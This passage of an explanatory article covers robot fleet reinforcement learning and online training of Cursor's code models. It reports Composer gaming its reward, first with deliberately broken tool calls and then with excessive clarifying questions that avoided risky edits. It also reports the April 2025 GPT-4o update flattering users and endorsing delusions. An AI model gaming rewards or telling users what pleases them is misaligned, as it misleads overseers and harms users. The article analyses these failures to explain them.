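The three hours are clock time, and several robots were probably working at once. If there were four, as in the team's other restocking tests, they collected up to 12 hours of experience. Each of those hours would still have raised the success rate about 40 times as much as an hour of demonstrations. This ratio is rough because the 3.6-point gain from the demonstrations could be due to chance, with only about 200 test trials per policy. People also corrected the robots during SOP, so the result doesn't show what the robots could have learned alone. It does suggest that an hour of an operator's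 time helps more when spent correcting the current policy's mistakes than when spent recording demonstrations.

### Learning While Deploying: a critic for long tasks

Copying corrections helped less in tasks lasting several minutes. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AgiBot robots on four kinds of shelf restocking and four long tasks: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Their system, LWD, uses full reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise.

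Training begins with 652 hours of recordings, about a third of which show failures. For 188 of those hours, people deliberately explored ways the task could go wrong. The robots then practise for four hours, together collecting about 60 hours of new experience. Meanwhile, training continues on roughly equal amounts of old and new data.

LWD trains a critic, which rates actions, and a value function, which rates situations. A value function that gives only one number per situation can hide large differences between the possible actions. Suppose the recordings contain ten ways of pouring tea from a certain position, and the critic rates seven of them at 0.2 and three at 0.9. The average, 0.41, doesn't show that some of the pours work well.

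LWD's value function instead learns the whole distribution of these ratings, using 201 bins as RECAP's does. But where RECAP averages over the bins, LWD picks a *quantile*, the value that a fraction τ of the ratings do not exceed, and trains the critic towards

reward during this action + γ^H × (τ-quantile of the ratings in the next situation).

H is the number of steps in an action, here 30, or one second of movement. In the tea example, the quantile is 0.2 for τ = 0.6 and 0.9 for τ = 0.8. With a high τ, an earlier action therefore gets credit for reaching a position from which a good pour is possible. The estimate is optimistic but, like RECAP's, it relies only on actions that a robot or person has taken.

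Too much optimism is risky when the network is unsure, so LWD lowers τ as the distribution becomes more spread out:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 × spread, kept between a minimum and a maximum.

The spread runs from 0, when all the probability is in one bin, to 1, when the bins are equally likely. The base value of τ is 0.6 for the old recordings and 0.9 during live practice. A spread of 0.5 would lower τ from 0.9 to 0.75.

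The next step is to improve the policy. The critic's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to a movement would raise the estimated return fastest, such as tilting the teapot slightly further. But the policy produces each movement by refining random noise in several steps, and sending the gradient back through all those steps of a large network is slow and unstable. LWD uses a method called Q-learning with adjoint matching:

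1. A frozen copy of the original, imitation-trained policy refines noise into a movement.
2. The critic supplies its gradient for the finished movement.
3. The method works backwards from this gradient to calculate a small correction for each refinement step.
4. The policy trains on each step separately, learning to make the frozen copy's step with the correction added.

In theory, this leads to

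new policy ∝ original policy × e^(Q/λ),

where Q is the critic's estimate and λ limits how far the policy can move. The experiments used λ = 2. Two movements that were equally likely, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, would then have probabilities of 60% and 40%. This is a small change to one decision, but a five-minute task contains about 300 such decisions.

| Method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
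|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76% | 68% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 85% | 73% |
| RECAP | 85% | 77% |
| LWD, old recordings only | 88% | 79% |
| LWD, after live practice | 95% | 91% |

A version of LWD whose value function gave a single number instead of a whole distribution scored only 78% on the long tasks after live practice. This supports learning the distribution, although the team ran each comparison only on its own robots and tasks.

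On the long tasks, evaluators scored every step separately and gave half a point for a step that needed a second try or had a small flaw, so the 95% is not the share of tasks completed. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, the robot would complete all six only 57% of the time.

### Collective Experience Learning: using failures to find successes

SOP and LWD both used human takeovers during live practice. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October, did without them at this stage. They call the approach Collective Experience Learning. The robots copy their own successful attempts, and each failure determines which parts of those attempts they study most:

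1. The robots attempt the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure. Successful recordings go into a shared store.
2. The system describes every frame by its camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. When an attempt fails, it takes up to three seconds of recording, ending a third of a second before the end. Skipping the last frames leaves out some of what happens after the task has already gone wrong.
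4. It searches every successful recording for the passage most like those three seconds, allowing for differences in speed, and keeps the ten closest matches. It adds a second before and after each match.
5. It raises the priority of the actions in those passages.
6. The policy trains to copy actions from the store, drawing them in proportion to their priority. The failed actions are never copied.

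For example, if a robot tips the lid over while closing a phone box, the search finds ten recordings of robots placing the lid correctly from a similar position. Each recording may come from a different robot.

The priority rule is

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the action inside a retrieved passage.

A new action starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside one retrieved passage, its priority rises to 0.44 + 1 = 1.44, while other new actions fall to 0.44, so the policy is about three times as likely to train on it as on the others. If failures of the same kind keep leading to its retrieval, its priority approaches a ceiling of about 8.3, then fades once the failures stop.

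Retrieval made a large difference. With 16 robots practising phone packaging, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. A version without retrieval, which drew evenly from all the successes, reached 64.2%, below the 79.2% of the policy it started from. A policy that copies only successes can still get worse if most of the examples show parts of the task it could already do.

### What 120 trials can establish

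The team tested the final policies on two robots that had collected none of the training data, with 60 trials on each. The table gives the results for the largest fleet used on each task. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the success rate.

| Task | Robots in training | Before practice | After practice | People steering the robot | Range after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
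| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 95.4–99.9% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 94.1–99.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% | 92.9–99.1% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.4–96.6% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 94.1–99.5% |

For phone packaging, two failures in 120 trials are consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%. A robot that packed a box every three minutes might therefore fail between one and nine times in an eight-hour shift of 160 boxes. Even if all 120 trials had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been up to 2.5%, by the rule of three. The range is also calculated as if the trials were independent, although they came from only two robots.

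The improvements are nevertheless too large to be due to chance on every task except arranging flowers, where the policy was already nearly perfect. The comparison with people is weaker because they were steering the robots by remote control and their results varied widely. One operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts at phone packaging, while two others each succeeded in 19.

Collective Experience Learning also beat RECAP and RL Token on all five tasks, but the three methods used very different amounts of data. For phone packaging, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. RECAP trained on 1,436 recordings, including 458 new ones, in a single round. RL Token practised on one robot for about 40 episodes, with human corrections, and reached 85.0%, close to the 86.7% that Collective Experience Learning reached with 16 robots. The results show that a large fleet can replace further corrections, but not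 that Collective Experience Learning makes better use of each attempt.

### What more robots add

Yu and colleagues varied the number of robots but kept the practice time per robot the same, so larger fleets also collected more data.

| Robots practising phone packaging | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, so practice with four or eight robots made it worse. Success at phone charging also fell, from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes don't cover enough of the situations where the policy fails. The policy may also adapt too closely to a few machines and then do badly on the two test robots.

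The last increase in the table, from 64 to 96 robots, is a difference of four trials out of 120, which could be chance. The experiment also can't show whether 96 robots are better than 16 robots practising for six times as long. Extra robots save time either way, and they also add variety in hardware and calibration, which longer practice on the same 16 would not.

SOP's results show the time saved more clearly. One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% at restocking, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7. Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, though the paper calls the scaling near-linear. Total robot time rose from 2.9 hours with one robot to 4.8 hours with four, so each robot's experience became less productive as the fleet grew.

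The need for human corrections may also limit large fleets. Yu and colleagues used human-gated DAgger to train the starting policy for stool assembly, and its success rate fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16. They suggest that people had trouble monitoring so many robots, though differences in the data could also explain the drop.

Large fleets also break down often. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding lunch, and a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The causes included full computer memory, lost network connections and flat batteries. Because the other robots carried on, the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. A system that stopped every robot for five minutes after each fault would have collected 14% fewer attempts, according to a replay of the run. If the fleet had waited for every robot to finish before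 each update, it would have collected only a third as many attempts as it did.

A robot that restarts while the rest keep running could carry out an out-of-date movement. If its control program crashes while the central computer is working out the next movement, the answer may arrive after the restart, when the arm or the objects have moved. The system therefore marks every movement with the ID of the program run that requested it, and the restarted program discards any movement requested before the restart.

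### When no robot succeeds

Copying successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. If a success has a reward of 1 and a failure has a reward of 0, only the successful attempts determine which direction of change improves the policy. Yu and colleagues use this fact to prove that a small enough training step on the current policy's successes increases the success rate. They also show why retrieval should help, using a simplified model of a task with independent stages. In that model, an example from a stage that fails 30% of the time is worth nine times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time.

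The proof assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds. If it never does, the store is empty and there is nothing to retrieve after a failure. Deep Sea poses the same exploration problem for a single agent, and a very large fleet only partly solves it. If a policy had a one in 100,000 chance of completing a task, 9,834 attempts would have about a 9% chance of producing even one success.

People had largely solved that problem before the fleet began to practise. For phone packaging, a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in only 2 of 120 trials. Human corrections raised the success rate to 79.2%, and the robots' own experience added the remaining 19 points.

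Robots can usually succeed at a task and still fail every time in one particular situation. Suppose the phone box sometimes arrives upside down and every such attempt fails. The search always returns the ten closest passages, however poor the match, so it would probably return passages where the box is the right way up. The policy would train more on the actions in those passages and would not learn to turn the box over. Like RECAP, the method does not encourage the robots to try anything new.

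### Aiming practice at the weak points

In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) focus practice on the parts of a task where the robot fails. If a task has several stages and each must succeed, the chance of completing it is roughly the product of their success rates. With three stages at 98% and one at 50%, the robot would complete the task about 47% of the time. Making the three good stages perfect would raise this only to 50%, while improving the weak stage to 90% would raise it to 85%.

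Their system, PARTS, keeps a VLA frozen and adds a small policy for each weak stage. Each policy adjusts a few aspects of the VLA's movements, such as how tightly the gripper closes, within fixed limits. It earns a reward for completing its own stage, so it can learn even if the robot later fails the task. People choose the weak stages and write down what counts as success. AI coding agents then write programs that switch the small policies on, judge the results and reset the scene where the robot can.

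Practicing for 29 minutes raised the success rate at plugging in a network cable from 50% to 95%. The average score on two tasks for a two-armed robot rose from 32% to 61%. One task was putting earbuds in their case, scored by full success, and the other was sorting toy bricks, scored by the share sorted. The brick score rose from 54% to 82%, and the earbud success rate quadrupled. Together, these figures imply that the earbud success rate rose from about 10% to about 40%. Each test had only 20 episodes.

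PARTS makes exploration easier by shortening the task. The robot already succeeded at each chosen stage more than a quarter of the time, so it soon found successes to learn from. If it had never inserted an earbud, a reward for that stage would have been just as hard to find as a reward for the whole task.

In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), the robot chooses its own practice tasks. Its system, FIND, identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible with the objects on the table and favours those the robot does badly. Each attempt starts with the objects where the last one left them. After putting a cup on a plate, for instance, the robot could practise taking it off, so nobody would need to reset the table. This doesn't suit tasks that leave nothing useful to do next, such as sealing a box. The robot also can't practise tasks that aren't on the list.

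Another option is to move the hard situation into a simulator. *F4R* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds each real failure as a simulated tabletop scene and trains the policy there by reinforcement learning. Across four real tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 93.75% of the time in familiar conditions and 90% in unfamiliar ones, where they did 18.75 percentage points better than a policy trained by imitation with the same budget. A simulator can run far more attempts than a fleet, so a policy may reach a first success there that it would not reach on real robots. As with the packing bag in Erlangen, that success is useful only if the simulated objects behave like the real ones.

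### When an update makes every robot worse

When every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, a flaw in that policy also affects all of them. LWD sends a new version to all 16 robots every 50 training steps, and half of the versions arrive within 38 seconds. A long task takes three to five minutes, so a bad version can reach the whole fleet before the first attempt with it ends. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

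When Yu and colleagues trained the stool-assembly policy on corrections from a single robot, its success rate on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. In experiments by Su and colleagues, a rival method that retrained the VLA itself made it perform worse than the original model. The retrained VLA sometimes lost the ability to unplug a cable, which the original had done reliably.

The cable failure is an example of forgetting, like the Pong player that stopped avoiding the forbidden zone. SOP reduces the risk by giving every task equal weight and drawing at least a fifth of each task's training data from old demonstrations. LWD draws about half of its data from old recordings. But Pan and colleagues do not settle how a fleet can keep acquiring skills without forgetting earlier ones. PARTS leaves the VLA unchanged, so the original skills remain available whenever the small policies are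 switched off.

Collective Experience Learning trains a separate policy for each task. Its store of recordings excludes the original demonstrations and discards the oldest recordings. For phone packaging with 96 robots, the store holds about 2,400 successful attempts under the published settings, and the fleet could produce that many in less than two hours. If a robot recovers from a rare failure in the morning, the recording may therefore be gone by the time a robot fails in the same way that afternoon.

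One safeguard is to test each version before adopting it. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old policy available while the new one handles a limited number of tasks. They adopt the new version only if it improves the target skills without reducing overall success or earlier skills by more than a small margin. In simulation, this system reached 73.8%, compared with 64.8% with an unchanging policy and 65.8% when training followed a fixed schedule and every version was adopted. Testing may not explain the whole difference, because the full system also waited to train until it had enough useful data.

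A large fleet could run such a test quickly. If eight of the 96 phone-packaging robots tried a new version, they would complete about 120 attempts in an hour. A policy that succeeded 98% of the time would fail about twice, and one that had dropped to 90% would fail about 12 times, so the drop would be easy to notice. Rare faults would take much longer to rule out. To show that the new version fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the eight robots would need to complete 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take about 25 hours. By then, a system like LWD would have produced many newer versions.

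### The work left for people

The 96 robots needed no demonstrations or corrections during their run, but people still labelled all 9,834 attempts and prepared the table for each new attempt. If labelling and preparation took one person a minute per attempt, 24 attempts a minute would keep 24 people busy. Staff also watched for danger and repaired hardware. On average, only 65 robots were moving, partly because others were waiting for a reset.

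The labels matter more here than in a system with human corrections, because they alone determine which actions the policy copies. If someone marks a badly closed box as a success, every robot may learn to close boxes that way. Retrieval could make the error worse, since a box that another robot fails to close may closely resemble the mislabelled one.

In PARTS, a program could automatically check whether the robot had lifted a brick or plugged in a cable. But a camera can't easily distinguish an earbud seated properly in its case from one resting on top, so a person checked those labels. A person also had to remove each inserted earbud because the robot's gripper could not.

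## Learning from users' choices: code completion in Cursor

In a code editor, users do the labelling and resetting that a robot fleet needs staff to do. They label a suggestion by accepting or ignoring it, then create the next situation by continuing to type.

Cursor, an AI code editor since renamed Grok Build, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and makes it if the programmer presses the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported that the model handled over 400 million requests a day and that the company was training it on users' responses. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer only for a moment, so trying out suggestions does little harm. The risk is that users accept code that doesn't help them, and the model learns to produce more of it.

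Researchers without a product need another source of reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, explains that completions are often fragments that can't run on their own, so researchers commonly reward similarity to the code a programmer wrote. This penalises correct suggestions written in a different style, even though a programmer can accept them.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

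Sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, and the best suggestion is none. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back, using a reward that works roughly like this:

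- +0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company can change this threshold by changing the rewards. For example, rewards of +0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one would lower it to 15%.

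This simple version undervalues long suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time earns only 0.15, although it saves far more typing. Cursor's real reward therefore also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. However, *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) warns that extra lines can earn spurious reward, and adds a term to regulate how many the model writes.

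Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who accepts a long suggestion after checking it for 11 seconds would therefore teach the model that the suggestion was bad.

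Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, then for every 1,000 suggestions it made, the new model would make 790, with 303 acceptances instead of 300 and 487 rejections instead of 700. That is an improvement for anyone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

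### Why the data has to be fresh

Like PPO, Tab's *policy gradient* method makes well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. It estimates the direction in which to change the model's weights from

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(action | state)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to an action. The gradient of a logarithm includes a division by π, so each example of a rare action counts for more. This exactly compensates for its rarity, provided the current model produced the data.

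Suppose there are two possible suggestions, A and B, at some point in a program. The old model showed A 90% of the time, and the current model shows each of them 50% of the time.

| | Suggestion A | Suggestion B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user accepts | 40% | 60% |
| Average reward | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Weight in the update, using the current model's data | 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.35 |
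| Weight in the update, using the old model's data | 0.9 × 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.07 |

Fresh data pushes the model towards B, the better suggestion, but the old data pushes it back towards A, only because A appears in it nine times as often. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting old examples, but the estimates become very noisy once the current model differs a lot from the one that produced the old data. HIL-SERL could reuse old robot data because it learned a value function for individual actions, which this method doesn't have.

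Each update therefore makes existing data slightly out of date, and the only way to get new data is to give users the new model. In 2025 Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per update, although many would have produced no suggestion or come from users whose data the company couldn't use. GitHub also trains Copilot's edit suggestions with reinforcement learning, but has released the results as a series of major updates.

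Even fresh data doesn't include users' responses to suggestions that Tab never showed. If the model wrongly learns to show nothing in an unusual programming language, the new data will contain almost no evidence of the mistake. Spotify's system could similarly overlook a podcast it had stopped recommending.

### Training a coding agent on live use

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no significant regression.

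Composer had already trained in simulated programming environments. These can reproduce a computer almost perfectly, since they run the same software as a real one, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Live training avoids this problem by using real users.

In a controlled comparison, live training raised the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These measures are more informative than a keypress because an edit has to stay in the code for some time to count. But an agent that attempted only easy edits would also have a high rate of edits kept, and Composer's training at one point pushed it toward doing so.

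### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer first learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model has to issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor discarded examples with an invalid call, so a task that ended in one could never earn a negative reward.

The arithmetic resembles Tab's. If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call gets 0 because it is discarded. Discarding broken calls doesn't directly reward them, but as training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls. Tab was designed to show nothing, for a reward of 0, when a suggestion was likely to fail, whereas Composer's way of avoiding a negative reward was an accident of data cleaning.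 The company fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as failures.

The second exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The company noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

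Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true, but it's uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want. Engineers noticed the problem with clarifying questions because they happened to be watching a separate measurement, the editing rate. An exploit that users liked and that didn't affect any metric the company tracked could last much longer.

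### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI released such a change in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. It praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of it supporting delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

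OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and not go back to change the rating if the answer later leads to a bad decision.

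OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was almost certain to, because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which would favour flattery for the same reason the reward did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

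Cursor's model learns continuously online, whereas OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT separately, using feedback as one of many signals. It then tested the new version and released it as a single update, one of a handful in a year. Infrequent releases gave people time to examine the model, and the time was useful because testers raised doubts, but OpenAI misjudged how much weight to give the evidence.

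Continuous learning could make the same kind of drift harder to see, because each step is small. Suppose a company accepts any new version that scores no more than 1% worse than the last one on some measure of honesty. At one release every five hours, there would be 24 releases in five days, and the score could fall to 0.99^24 ≈ 79% of its starting value without any version failing the test. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch this, but only if the company measures honesty.

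### Small trials and quick retreats

A *staged release* gives a new version to a small share of users before the rest. This is easy to do with software, and the trial soon includes enough uses to detect small effects. If 10% of Composer's sessions led to a dissatisfied message, a standard test would need roughly 150,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.13% reduction in that rate. For Tab, a trial on 1% of requests would include 4 million requests a day. If a particular recognisable fault didn't appear in any of them, the rule of three would put the fault's rate below one in a million.

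"Recognisable" is the important condition, because a larger trial of the GPT-4o update would have measured users' approval more precisely and made the case for release look stronger.

OpenAI completed the release of the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed its standing instructions that night as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A rollback does not undo what people did on the model's advice, just as withdrawing a version of Tab leaves the code it wrote in users' programs. In continuous training, engineers also have to fix the reward, or the next few updates may bring the fault back.

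OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early.

Cursor's fast update cycle works less well when feedback is delayed. Users usually react to Composer's output within an hour, but the company expects agents to work alone for longer and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback on a finished piece of work would be more informative than a reaction to one edit, but it would arrive later. If users respond after six hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, all the feedback concerns a model that the company has already replaced.

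### Consent to the trial

Volunteers for an early version know that they are testing something. Most people who received the April update didn't know, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Not knowing matters little when the risk is an unwanted line of code, but it matters a good deal more when someone is asking a chatbot about their mental health. Volunteers aren't a perfect substitute for other users, though, because enthusiasts may use a product differently from people who come to it in distress.

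According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may use customers' code, prompts and editing actions to train its models unless they turn on Privacy Mode. People make this choice when they create an account, and Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, admits to having allowed training by accident. The overview describes no similar choice about receiving experimental versions. Firms with confidential code have the most reason to turn Privacy Mode on, so their kind of work may be scarce in the training data.

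A programmer's code often belongs to an employer or a client, who may never have seen the setting. The company holding the data can also change. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported Cursor's new name on 30 November. Days after the purchase, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) found that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service by default for paying customers without publishing data terms for it.

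The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports a more serious concern from the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent Cursor was developing for SpaceX. An investigation doesn't show that any confidential data reached SpaceX. If some did, deleting the files would not remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

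OpenAI had more bargaining power than an individual programmer. It had planned to stop supplying models to the editor after the takeover, but on 2 December it agreed to continue. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX's tool may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.
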